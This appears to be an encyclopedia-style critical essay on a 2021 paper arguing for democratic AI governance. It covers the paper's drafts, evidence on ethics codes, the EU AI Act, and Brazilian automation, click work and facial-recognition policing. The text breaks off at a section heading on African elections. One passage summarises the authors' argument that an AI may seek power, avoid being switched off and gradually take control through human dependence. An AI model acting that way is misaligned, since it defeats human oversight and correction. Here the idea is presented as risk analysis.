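# "Good AI for the Present of Humanity" by Corrêa and de Oliveira, and its case for democratic AI governance

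## The paper, its authors and how its argument took shape

*Good AI for the Present of Humanity: Democratizing AI Governance* (2021) is a paper by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and Nythamar de Oliveira, two philosophers in Brazil, about who should control artificial intelligence (AI). AI governance means the laws, rules and institutions through which a society steers the technology. When the paper appeared, much of it consisted of ethics guidelines, documents in which companies, governments or other bodies state principles for AI, such as transparency or privacy. These guidelines usually have no legal force, and rules that no court can enforce are called soft law. Corrêa and de Oliveira thought soft law could not restrain a powerful industry. They wanted binding regulation and a public with the deciding voice in it.

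They also wanted ethicists to pay more attention to present harms, meaning damage from AI systems already in use, such as lost work, underpaid data labelling and wrongful arrests. Many of their cases come from Brazil, but they complain on behalf of the wider Global South, a loose name for the poorer and formerly colonised countries, mostly in Latin America, Africa and parts of Asia. The word "present" in the title marks a contrast with long-term risk, the possible damage from much more capable future AI, up to human extinction. The two philosophers wrote that they had no wish to see a powerful AI turn everything within its reach into paper clips (an allusion to a thought experiment about a machine with a single badly chosen goal), and that they did not mean to belittle research that tries to prevent such things, but they asked, "what about present humanity?"

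In 2021 Corrêa was a doctoral student and de Oliveira a full professor, both in philosophy at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul (PUCRS) in Porto Alegre. Corrêa also had a master's degree in electrical engineering. They had already worked together on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want or value, before they argued that it was favoured over present problems. In July 2020 Corrêa and de Oliveira (2020) published *Modelos Dinâmicos Aplicados à Aprendizagem de Valores em Inteligência Artificial*, an article on a central alignment problem, how a machine could learn human values, in *Veritas*, their university's philosophy journal. They suggested that the difficulty might lie in trying to write goals and values down as symbols or representations, and drew on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that such methods capture human experience badly.

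The paper appeared in *The AI Ethics Journal*, in a special edition for a 2021 conference on the "Democratization of AI". The conference was named after AIRES, the AI Robotics Ethics Society, a non-profit that Aaron Hui founded in 2018. According to Corrêa's publication list on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, the society had chapters at several American universities and one at PUCRS.

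"Democratization of AI" can mean giving more people AI tools to use, letting more people build them, or spreading the profits. It can also refer to governance. *Democratising AI* (2023), a later attempt to distinguish these senses, describes democratising AI governance as distributing influence over decisions about AI to a wider set of stakeholders and to the people those decisions affect. Corrêa and de Oliveira wanted people to have this kind of influence, which a free chatbot does not give them.

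The publication date of "Good AI for the Present of Humanity" varies by source. The PDF gives 16 July 2021, the journal's web page gives 17 July, and the ready-made citation on Corrêa's own page gives 2023. The web version also includes a passage, missing from the PDF, in which Corrêa and de Oliveira ask why companies automate the work of drivers and not the work of managers, and why nobody has automated coltan mining in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

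### From acceleration to governance

The paper's argument went through a year of rewriting before publication. Corrêa posted the first version on arXiv, an open archive for research papers, on 8 July 2020. The thirteenth version appeared there on 17 August 2021, a month after the journal published the paper. Version 3 has a different title, *The Automation of Acceleration: AI and the Future of Society*, and lists Corrêa as the only author.

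"Acceleration" is a term from critical theory, a tradition of social philosophy that examines society to expose and change its power relations. Corrêa (2020), in *AI & Society*, another of the early versions, began the explanation of acceleration with primate evolution. Primates need large brains because life among other clever primates is hard. Larger brains produced better tools, better tools sped up social life, and a faster social life rewarded still more cleverness. For modern societies, Corrêa relied on the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who connects new technology with faster social change and sees capitalism as one of the forces behind both. A producer in a competitive market has to keep speeding up to survive. Eventually the pace exceeds what human workers can manage, and the producer automates. Corrêa wrote that the present wave was different because AI was starting to outdo people in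 thinking, while earlier machines had outdone them in strength and speed.

Much of the rest of that draft is a survey of risks. Corrêa went through the pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018, biased facial recognition, the use of personal data in election campaigns, camera surveillance in China and the loss of jobs, and then gave a fairly technical list of open problems in AI safety. Governance came in by way of alignment. Corrêa listed four things that "aligned" might mean:

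- the AI does literally what its instructions specify;
- it does what the person giving the instructions intended;
- it does what people would want after thinking their preferences through and making them consistent;
- it follows the combined preferences of society, or of the whole world.

The last of these raises a political problem, since somebody has to find out what the world prefers and decide how to combine the answers. Corrêa cited the Moral Machine experiment, an online study that gathered 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, as evidence that moral views differ between cultures. Yet a survey of 84 sets of ethics guidelines had found none from South America or Africa. If the debate about values was to respect moral differences, more countries had to take part in it. Corrêa called this situation "a misaligned society", and the published paper also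 treats alignment as a problem for the AI industry and the world around it as well as for the machines.

At this stage, Corrêa proposed a mild remedy, still aiming for a worldwide consensus on standards and guidelines but wanting more voices in it. The practical suggestions, which came from an article by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, were to make research agendas international, translate the main documents, hold the big conferences on other continents and set up student exchanges. Corrêa was also fairly favorable to the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous future profits, and described it as a way for companies to show their commitment to the common good. In the published text, Corrêa and de Oliveira gave the clause one unfavorable paragraph, raising the criticism that it is "just an advertising solution".

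By October 2020, version 7 of the paper had the main title *Good AI for the Present of Humanity* and most of the diagnosis. Corrêa had added to the reference list the studies of professional codes that the published paper uses as evidence that guidelines do not change behaviour. He had also added material on women in the industry and expanded the discussion of what Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac call decolonial AI, roughly the idea that poorer countries should break their technological dependence on richer ones and that the needs of marginal groups should guide the rules. The conclusion comes directly after this discussion, and this version does not propose a treaty, a court or a public vote.

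Between October 2020 and 17 July 2021, the preprint gained a second author, its full title and a plan for an international treaty, prosecutions and experiments with direct democracy. The journal received the manuscript in March or April 2021, so the conference on democratization may well have prompted the political turn, though that is a guess from the dates. The bylines don't show whether the political part came from de Oliveira. The plan and the second name appeared in the same nine months, but Corrêa, writing alone, had already ended the October version with a call for AI ethics to challenge the power structures of the technology industry.

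A small edit to the conclusion illustrates the change. In October Corrêa listed "the sovereignty of a country" among the things that mattered more than the technical problems then in fashion, and the published version changes this to "the sovereignty of the people". The early complaint was that whole countries were left out of the debate. But a country can join the debate, represented by a minister or a company lawyer, without giving a driver in São Paulo any more say. The published paper tries to address both kinds of exclusion, which is partly why its remedy has an international half and a local half.

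### Cyberpunk and the negative utopia

The published paper opens with a question that few papers on regulation would ask, namely what AI ethics has to do with cyberpunk. Cyberpunk is a branch of science fiction about societies in which technology has advanced and life has, for most people, got worse. Corrêa and de Oliveira named Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar* and William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. (They placed all three writers among the innovations of the 1980s and 1990s, which suits only Gibson; the other two novels date from 1968.)

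Corrêa and de Oliveira argued that cyberpunk writers do something similar to critical theorists, who look at society as it is and try to expose what is wrong with how power works in it. Cyberpunk writers extend existing tendencies into a bad future and let the reader recognise the present in the result. Corrêa and de Oliveira also cited the sociologist Jean Baudrillard for the idea that social change has become so fast that sociology begins to resemble science fiction, because it has to anticipate changes while they are happening.

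The literary scholar Robert Tally's idea that "the utopian impulse must be negative" connects the two kinds of criticism. Tally argues that we should criticise the existing system, by identifying its problems and their root causes, before we picture a perfect society, as utopias usually do. A negative utopia doesn't require anyone to know what the good society would look like, or even to agree about it. This suits the paper's argument, because Corrêa and de Oliveira insist that each society must define the social good for itself.

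Corrêa and de Oliveira then argued that AI ethics had very little of this critical spirit. Ethicists were mostly producing guidelines that the industry could choose whether to follow. In the abstract they asked whether the role of AI ethics was really to be "a soft and ambiguous version of the law", and answered no. In their view, laws may rest on ethical principles, but enforcing conduct is a job for law, and ethics that imitates law without the enforcement does neither job well. They thought ethicists should look for what the guidelines leave out: income inequality, war, the natural environment, and who can take part.

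This is a harsher verdict than in the early draft, where Corrêa described machine ethics as "a conscious response" to the cyberpunk critique and counted the call for AI safety measures as a form of the negative utopian impulse. The published version changes "conscious" to "soft". The earlier judgement seems fairer, at least about research on long-term risk. Somebody who describes how a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity, and asks what would have to change to prevent it, is extrapolating a terrible future to criticise the present, which is what Corrêa and de Oliveira admired in cyberpunk. If that research lacks something, it is an interest in power: who owns the systems, who does the badly paid work behind them, and which countries write the rules. That interest comes from critical theory, and the paper could make its case with critical theory alone.

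After the introduction, the published PDF does not mention cyberpunk again until the closing paragraph, where Corrêa and de Oliveira group it with "anarchical libertarian views" and draw from it a preference for decentralised government. This preference fits the local half of their proposal but is harder to reconcile with an international treaty and a court that can jail company owners.

The connection with critical theory lasted longer. *A decolonial critical theory of artificial intelligence*, a later article, again draws on the tradition's Brazilian and Latin American form to argue for a more participatory and egalitarian democracy, which AI systems and digital government would help bring about.

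### The argument in outline

Behind the literary frame, Corrêa and de Oliveira argue that ethics guidelines fail because nobody has to follow them and, on the evidence they cite, professionals who read them behave much as they did before. They also argue that the people AI harms most have no part in writing the rules, since the guidelines come almost entirely from rich countries, while much of the harm falls on drivers, data labellers and black Brazilians facing police cameras. The two philosophers conclude that the public must decide which AI technologies a society accepts, with international bodies protecting its right to do so.

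Those two premises alone do not establish the need for public control. If guidelines fail because they lack force, a parliament could pass a binding law without giving public opinion any special role. If some countries are missing from the debate, its organisers could invite them, which is more or less what Corrêa had proposed in 2020. The argument needs a further premise, which Corrêa and de Oliveira supply almost in passing. They say that the social good "must always be defined in local terms", and by the majority of the people who live in a place, so that no company, expert panel or foreign government can settle it for them. Someone who thinks that experts or elected legislators can judge the public's interest well enough could accept everything the paper reports about guidelines and Brazil and still want a different remedy.

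## Why the authors think ethics guidelines fail

Anyone who wants binding AI law, with or without a public vote, must explain why voluntary guidelines are not enough. Corrêa and de Oliveira argue that guidelines do not change conduct, and that the people who write them leave out unemployment, exploited labour and other harms that affect the poor most.

### Do codes of ethics change conduct?

The evidence on conduct comes mainly from an experiment with software developers. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. The ACM offers its code as a basis for ethical decisions, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had checked whether it served that purpose.

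They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company built its culture on the ACM code, which they could read in a short version and, through a link, in full. The control group learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. All participants then responded to the same eleven dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Most of the dilemmas came from questions programmers had posted on an online forum. In one, participants decided whether to copy data to a personal drive to keep working at home. Another resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected official tests and cut the car's pollution during them.

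The two groups showed no statistically significant difference on any of the eleven dilemmas, among either the students or the professionals. Some students might have ignored the code, so the researchers checked who had opened it or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page. Excluding the two who had done neither did not change the result.

Corrêa and de Oliveira use this result to support their view that guidelines serve more as marketing than as regulation. (They slightly misquote the finding of no effect "despite our stated goal", where the original has "its", meaning the code's goal.) But the experiment was small, and failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. On one dilemma about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (71%) chose the first option, against 28 of the 56 who didn't (50%). Even that gap was not significant after the researchers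 corrected for running many tests. It may well be chance, since one large gap in eleven comparisons is not unusual. But an experiment too small to distinguish a difference of 21 percentage points from chance would also miss many real but moderate effects. In a 2018 press release from NC State, the university where the team worked, Murphy-Hill said only that they "were unable to find any effect".

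The control group also makes the result harder to interpret. Its members had heard that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder, which may itself have influenced their answers. The study also measured only what people said they would do in imaginary situations, with no boss, deadline or salary involved. In one way this supports Corrêa and de Oliveira's argument, because a code that can't change answers to a questionnaire is unlikely to change behaviour when people have something to lose. But a code may help in ways that a questionnaire doesn't measure, for instance by giving an employee something to cite when refusing an order.

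Corrêa and de Oliveira add that several studies in other professions found that codes of ethics had little or no effect, but their selection of sources is one-sided. Their main source, a paper by McNamara and colleagues, cites six earlier experiments with simulated decisions in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two in which the code made no significant difference. Corrêa and de Oliveira cite both studies that found no significant difference but, in that passage, none of the six that found an improvement.

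It is also unclear how much an experiment on individual developers can reveal about AI guidelines, since many are written for other readers. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 sets of guidelines and found that 27 addressed several audiences, 24 addressed the issuing organisation's own members or staff, and only three were specifically for developers or designers. Whether a company keeps its promise to be transparent may have little to do with what one programmer remembers of it.

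A better argument for the same conclusion doesn't depend on the experiment. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, pointed out that a company that breaks its own guidelines risks little more than some damage to its reputation or perhaps the loss of its membership in a professional association. Meanwhile it earns money by moving fast, and its engineers usually have neither the training nor the standing to object. Hagendorff quoted the sociologist Ulrich Beck's remark that ethics "plays the role of a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". There are exceptions, such as when Google gave up a military project called Maven after its employees protested, though Hagendorff suspected that fear for the company's reputation had contributed.

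The Volkswagen case is a useful comparison because the company was breaking the law. Engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities, and the cars went on sale. Binding rules did not prevent the fraud, but they made Volkswagen pay about $30 billion once it came out, which no ethics guideline can do.

### What the guideline writers left out

Corrêa and de Oliveira rely on Jobin and colleagues and on Hagendorff for what the guidelines contain. Jobin and colleagues found five principles in more than half of the 84 documents they reviewed: transparency (in 73), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Corrêa and de Oliveira report these five correctly. Sustainability appeared in only 14 documents and solidarity in six.

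Hagendorff compared 22 prominent guidelines and counted an issue only if the document gave it at least a paragraph, except in very short documents. Corrêa and de Oliveira correctly report that nine of the 22 mention labour rights and technological unemployment, but they wrongly say that two mention the lack of diversity in the AI industry. Hagendorff counted seven. An earlier draft (Hagendorff 2019) doesn't explain the error, since the count there was six out of 21.

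Two issues in the published table do have a count of two: cultural differences in how to design AI ethically, and AI's hidden costs, including energy, raw materials and the low-paid work of labelling data. Perhaps Corrêa and de Oliveira read the wrong line. If so, they missed the chance to cite the hidden-costs figure for data labelling, one of their main examples. Both documents that discuss these costs are reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. None of the company guidelines in the sample discusses these costs.

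The correction weakens the complaint about diversity but doesn't refute it, because two thirds of the guidelines still don't mention the subject. Much also depends on what counts as diversity. Jobin and colleagues put diversity, inclusion and equality under "justice and fairness", the second most common principle in their survey. Guideline writers often say that AI systems should treat different people fairly, but less often ask who gets to build them.

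Hagendorff explained this pattern by pointing out that privacy, fairness and accountability, which appear in about 80% of the guidelines, are problems for which engineers can build tools, such as software that checks a model for bias. Low pay for data labellers has no such technical fix. Hagendorff also found that only two of the 22 documents, the Montréal Declaration from a Canadian university and AI Now's 2019 report, explicitly discuss democratic control of AI. Corrêa and de Oliveira don't mention this finding, although it is closer to their subject than the one they misreport.

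Corrêa and de Oliveira are also slightly wrong about where the guidelines come from. They say that no document in the two surveys had any connection with South America, Africa or the Middle East, but Jobin and colleagues' list includes a set of principles from Smart Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates.

### A larger count, and a law

Two years later, Corrêa and de Oliveira did their own count with nine colleagues in *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023). They combined two public collections of guidelines, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more, which gave them 200 documents from 37 countries. Team members divided up the reading and recorded each document's origin, principles and legal force, among other features. One person then rechecked everything for consistency. The team also published the data, which they said none of the earlier surveys they discussed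 had done.

They classed 98% of the documents as soft law and found that nine (4.5%) proposed legally binding rules. The two groups overlap because a document can contain both. Governments, which can make law while companies and charities cannot, had issued about a quarter of the documents, but fewer than one in five of those proposed anything binding.

The 98% figure describes documents that the team found by searching for phrases such as "Artificial Intelligence Principles". Such a search favors statements of principle over laws, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the rules affecting AI are voluntary. The sample includes only one African document, but by one count that the team cites, 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had laws on privacy and data protection. Those laws limit what AI companies may do even if nobody calls them AI guidelines. Nearly two thirds of the sample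 also dates from 2017 to 2019, before most governments had begun to legislate on AI.

Latin America contributed seven documents, or 3.5%, three of them from Brazil, while the United States contributed 58. The team read only English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, so the count probably misses a good deal of Chinese activity. China supplied just 11 documents, although it published more AI research than the United States in 2019. Language less easily explains the Latin American figure, because the mostly Brazilian team could read both of the region's main languages. The two collections they started from may have missed documents, but the shortage looks at least partly real.

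The survey also shows that guideline writers use the same words for different things, a weakness that matters as much as the lack of legal force. In one document, fairness means that AI should create social and economic opportunities for everyone, and in another it means that AI should not harm people unjustly. A company could meet the second definition without doing anything for the poor. Most documents make developers accountable for their systems, while a few extend accountability to users and even to algorithms. When terms are this loose, it's difficult to show that anybody has broken a guideline, let alone punish them.

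The European Union has since adopted binding rules in its AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, bans some uses of AI and attaches legal duties to others. As The Next Web reported in August 2026, the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and for some police work, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The postponed duties include many of the rules closest to the harms that worried Corrêa and de Oliveira, and they will protect people in Europe.

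The Act supports the view that guidelines were not enough, since European legislators evidently agreed. It fits less well with Hagendorff's suspicion that companies' guidelines help to prevent legislation. An expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines in 2019, and the preamble to the Act refers to them. Soft law may have helped prepare for binding law here, although the group worked for a government and not for a company. The legislators passed the Act in the ordinary way, without first asking the public to approve particular technologies.

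### Present humanity and future humanity

Corrêa and de Oliveira raise their question about present humanity just after listing some problems in alignment research, such as how to build an AI that lets people correct it. They soon also ask, "Who will survive to enjoy the pleasures of aligned AI in the future?"

These questions can be read as a point about justice, that some people are losing their jobs or freedom to the development of AI now, while others may benefit later. That complaint stands even if alignment research takes nothing away from anyone. But the contrast also suggests that concern for the future has displaced concern for the present, which is a claim that can be checked.

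It does not hold for the guidelines. Corrêa and colleagues classed 47% of their 200 documents as concerned with short-term problems, 52% with both short and long-term ones, and only about 2% (1.5% elsewhere in the article) mainly with the long term. The middle group is broad enough to include labour displacement and the environment along with existential risk, so the figures don't show how many documents seriously discuss extinction. Hagendorff went further and reported that none of the 22 guidelines discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual task. That can't be quite right, because the sample included OpenAI's charter, which is entirely about AGI. But the general impression is sound. The guidelines neglected long-term risk as well, and by 2023 Corrêa and colleagues were calling the lack of attention to safety "alarming".

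The guidelines' favourite topics, including privacy and explainability, concern AI that people already use. The guidelines therefore seem to favour problems that engineers know how to work on over problems about money and power. Corrêa and de Oliveira partly recognise this in their conclusion, where they say that decent work and popular sovereignty matter far more than the privacy of social media users, who can protect themselves by switching to Linux and the anonymous browser Tor. This advice is odd given that they demand regulation, and it doesn't help someone identified by a police camera in the street.

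AI research shows a similar pattern. Corrêa and colleagues report that about 2% of the 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, were related to safety. That figure includes work on fairness and privacy, so it covers research on both present and future harms.

The public might still have a limited capacity for worry. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were, or how much they would matter, though not every experiment included all three questions.

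The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. People's ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

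In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction (P = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi tested this again in the third and larger study and found no drop. On the evidence so far, reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But the experiments measured opinions after only a handful of headlines, and they did not include people in Brazil. Critics who speak of distraction are also often thinking of where governments and funders put their money, which a survey of newspaper readers can't show.

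Present harms may be a more useful subject than extinction for people who want public pressure on AI companies. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern grows when people hear about nearer harms such as lost work and damage to mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support this. Some of the researchers work for organisations that try to influence the AI debate, so they have an interest in which messages persuade people. If they are right, even someone whose main fear is extinction has a practical reason to talk about jobs.

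Corrêa and de Oliveira never chose between the two concerns. In September 2021, two months after "Good AI for the Present of Humanity" appeared, they published *Singularity and Coordination Problems*, an essay on existential risk. In it, they went through the standard reasons for taking the danger seriously. An AI can be extremely capable and still have goals that no human shares. Whatever its goals are, it will usually achieve them better if it gains power and avoids being switched off. They cited mathematical work suggesting that, in a simplified model, most goals one could give an AI would encourage it to seek power. They also thought that once scientists understood general intelligence well enough in theory, building it might take no more than an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

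Corrêa and de Oliveira considered a sudden AI takeover less realistic than a gradual one, in which people come to depend on AI systems more and more until the systems are, in a way, in control. An AI would not have to be cleverer than humans in general to be dangerous, as long as it was much better at something that mattered, such as breaking into computers. Their example was WannaCry, malicious software that hit computers in more than 99 countries in 2017 and disrupted public health services. If the danger grows out of ordinary dependence, rules on how companies may use AI today are also a precaution against later loss of control.

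Corrêa and de Oliveira conclude in the essay, based on the COVID-19 pandemic, that the biggest obstacle to managing existential risks is countries' inability to coordinate. They say nearly the same in "Good AI for the Present of Humanity", where they complain that the race between the United States, China and the European Union is damaging "our capacity for global coordination". There, however, the complaint is part of their case for a treaty to protect people from the AI that companies are already selling.

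## Work, policing and exclusion in Brazil and the Global South

Corrêa and de Oliveira's case for binding rules depends on showing that AI is already harming people while guideline writers discuss other things. They cite harm to drivers and data labellers, in Brazilian police stations, and in two African elections. Their general complaints are mostly sounder than the numbers and examples they use to support them.

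### Jobs at risk

Corrêa and de Oliveira write that technology will eliminate about 47% of 702 American occupations over 20 years. The number comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which instead estimated that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. That is a share of jobs, not of occupations, and it describes what machines might become able to do "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs companies would actually automate.

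The estimate depends on a fairly small set of judgements. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne took 70 occupations they felt sure about and marked each one 1 if computers could do all its tasks and 0 if not. They described every occupation by nine scores from an American job database, covering abilities that were hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical model learned which scores went with a 1 and estimated the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. They counted anything above 0.7 as high risk. When they trained the model on half of the 70 occupations and tested it on the other half, it reproduced their labels well, which shows that the labels were consistent but not that they were right.

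Corrêa and de Oliveira add that the estimate can be used for Latin America. Frey and Osborne give a reason to doubt this, since they note that companies may buy labour-saving machines only where labour is scarce or expensive compared with capital. A machine that pays for itself in Chicago may not do so in Recife. The paper's other evidence here is that Brazil had 12.8 million unemployed people in mid-2020, but that figure mostly reflects the pandemic. By 2025 the country's unemployment rate had fallen to its lowest since the current series began in 2012.

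Corrêa and de Oliveira also thought that companies were choosing whose work to automate. They argued that automation always hits the less favoured part of the working class, while companies leave administrative and managerial jobs alone even though AI could in principle do them. This was only half right in 2021. Frey and Osborne did find that low-paid workers were the most exposed, and they rated most managers as fairly safe because negotiating and persuading are hard for machines. But they put most office and administrative support jobs in the same first wave of automation as driving. One of the paper's own Brazilian examples is a company that dismissed more than 90 university teachers in May 2020 and replaced them with monitors and proofreading software.

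Since then the order has largely reversed. AI has not replaced most drivers, but AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Frey and Osborne had used mathematicians as an example of creative workers who are hard to automate, but AI has now solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

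Much of this has a technical explanation. Text and code are plentiful training data, and a programmer can test a faulty program without hurting anyone, while testing a faulty car can injure people. There are also practical reasons why nobody has automated coltan mining. Cramped work spaces are one of the nine obstacles to automation in Frey and Osborne's model, and employers have little reason to buy machines where miners earn very little.

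The complaint about power still holds if it is about owners. Corrêa and de Oliveira describe the administrators and developers of an imaginary transport company as "owners of the means of production", but most people in those jobs are employees. A company can replace its programmers and middle managers with AI and make its shareholders richer. The spread of AI into offices therefore refutes the claim about manual workers, but it also gives many more people a reason to ask who profits.

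### Click work

Data labellers are a better example, since their jobs exist because of AI. Many machine learning systems learn from labelled examples, such as photographs tagged with what they show, and companies pay people online a few cents per label. Corrêa and de Oliveira call this click work. They report that the companies usually don't guarantee a minimum wage, sometimes take a commission on each transaction, and give workers little help when a payment doesn't arrive. Their sources are an article on hidden labour behind automation and a 2014 newspaper report about Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, so this evidence isn't specific to Brazil.

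"Good AI for the Present of Humanity" does not describe how AI work is divided between countries, but Muldoon and Wu (2023) do in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*. They describe an international division of digital labour, which they see as a continuation of colonial economies. Western technology hubs keep the stable, well-paid jobs and export the precarious, low-paid and dangerous ones to poorer countries. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, whose work Muldoon and Wu discuss, think the old division between North and South matters less now because platforms extract data from everybody, to the benefit of elites in the United States and China. That may be true of data, but labelling is paid work, and wages differ enormously between countries.

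Labellers probably often take these jobs because the local alternatives are worse, but that doesn't excuse a company that fails to pay for work already done.

Corrêa and de Oliveira say that click work directly violates the guidelines of the International Labour Organization (ILO), and they also cite the right to fair pay in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The ILO text is a 2008 declaration that sets broad objectives, such as promoting employment and extending social protection. Neither declaration gives an unpaid labeller a way to sue. Both are soft law, which is awkward because the two philosophers object to soft law. A 1966 United Nations covenant made fair wages a binding obligation on states, but the United States, where many of the companies are based, never ratified it.

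### Facial recognition and the police

"Good AI for the Present of Humanity" reports that 90.5% of the people Brazilian police arrested through facial recognition and video monitoring in 2019 were black. The figure comes from Pablo Nunes, a political scientist at the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of researchers who monitor policing. The network counted 151 arrests in four states between March and October 2019, but the percentage covers only the cases in which it had information about race or a picture of the person, according to the Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato (2019). The Rio Times' *Under growing criticism, facial recognition reaches 20 states in Brazil* puts the number of those cases at 42. This means 38 of the 42 people were black, and the race of the other 109 people arrested is unknown.

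Black people were 38 of the 42, or 90.5%, which is more than their share of the population where police made most of the arrests. Bahia accounted for 51.7% of the arrests and Rio de Janeiro for 37.1%, as Brasil de Fato reported elsewhere. Black people, a category that in Brazilian statistics includes those who call themselves brown, make up 76.3% of the population in Bahia and 51.7% in Rio, according to *Pele alvo*, a report on police killings by Ramos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022). Weighting the two states by their arrests gives an expected share of about 66%. The gap is too large to put down to chance, provided that the 42 people were typical of the 151. They may not have been, for instance if pictures of some suspects were easier to find than pictures of others.

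Even a real racial gap wouldn't show that the software was biased. The cameras compare faces with a database of wanted people, so a system that made no mistakes would still reproduce the database's racial make-up. Police killings show an imbalance about as large, which can be explained without facial recognition. Ramos and colleagues found that, among the people police killed in 2021 whose race the state had recorded, 97.9% in Bahia and 87.3% in Rio were black.

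The software probably did little more than reproduce the imbalance in existing policing, perhaps adding errors of its own. Measuring those errors requires images of Brazilian faces with reliable information about race. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a face recognition benchmark, provides these, with race or colour declared by the people pictured.

Corrêa and de Oliveira connect the arrests with an order to modernise the police that Sérgio Moro, then justice minister, issued in October 2019. The count of 151 arrests ends that month, so most of them must have come before the order. Corrêa and de Oliveira also repeat Nunes's view that such policies have increased mass incarceration, but 151 arrests can't have added much to a prison population of more than 700,000.

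Corrêa and de Oliveira's evidence that the technology is inaccurate has a worse problem, which is that it almost certainly doesn't involve the technology. They cite a report by the state's public defenders, which lists at least 58 cases in Rio between June 2019 and March 2020 in which innocent people faced accusations or prison. About 70% of the accused were black. The paper calls these cases "false photographic recognition", but in Brazilian criminal procedure photographic recognition normally means that a victim or witness picks out a suspect from photographs at a police station. People almost certainly made these mistakes without any software, so the cases are good evidence of racial injustice in Rio's police stations but don't tell us about AI.

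Better evidence was available from a 2019 street festival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, where cameras captured more than 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts. Brasil de Fato reports that these led to 18 completed warrants and 15 arrests, and that over 96% of the alerts led to nothing. Some of those alerts may have correctly identified people whom the police failed to reach. But a system that searches a huge crowd for a handful of people will usually produce a high share of false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one face in 1,500, it would produce about 870 false alerts from 1.3 million faces.

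A false alert can be frightening. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, describes how cameras in Bahia mistook Davi, a young black man, for a wanted person. The system tracked him past 15 stations, over 22 kilometres, until police stopped him. They released him after confirming his identity.

The use of facial recognition in public security has grown a great deal in Brazil since the paper appeared. CESeC/DPU's *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a national survey by a security research centre and the federal public defenders, counted 337 active projects, which could watch 81 million Brazilians. A group from Corrêa and de Oliveira's university was among the survey's partners. São Paulo's system has 40,000 cameras. TPI Media Group describes arrests of the wrong people there, and a digital counter outside the control room that shows how many people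 the system has helped to jail.

Nobody has a full count of the arrests. According to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*, Nunes's centre later identified 184 arrests for 2019, again more than 90% of them of black people, and 509 for 2019 to 2022, but he warned that the true number was much higher. Bahia has since disclosed 1,750 arrests over six years. More than half were for minor offences such as theft and unpaid child support, according to Biometric Update's *Brazilian groups call for ban on facial recognition*, and about 80% of the agencies in the underlying study gave no arrest numbers. The research centre also knew of 24 failures of the technology between 2019 and April 2025, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). Because agencies disclose so little, that number is a minimum and can't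 be used to calculate an error rate.

According to the 2025 survey, Brazil still has no legislation on police use of these cameras. The country's data protection law treats facial data as sensitive but largely exempts public security. A bill on AI would ban live facial recognition in public places, though *Protecting Persona Biometric Data* (2025) notes exceptions such as finding crime victims or responding to an imminent threat. The ban's protection would depend on how broadly the police could interpret those exceptions. The newer evidence supports Corrêa and de Oliveira on this point more strongly than their own evidence did, because it shows that public authorities have put a large part of the population under cameras before settling the rules, often without publishing the results.

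### Elections in Nigeria and Kenya

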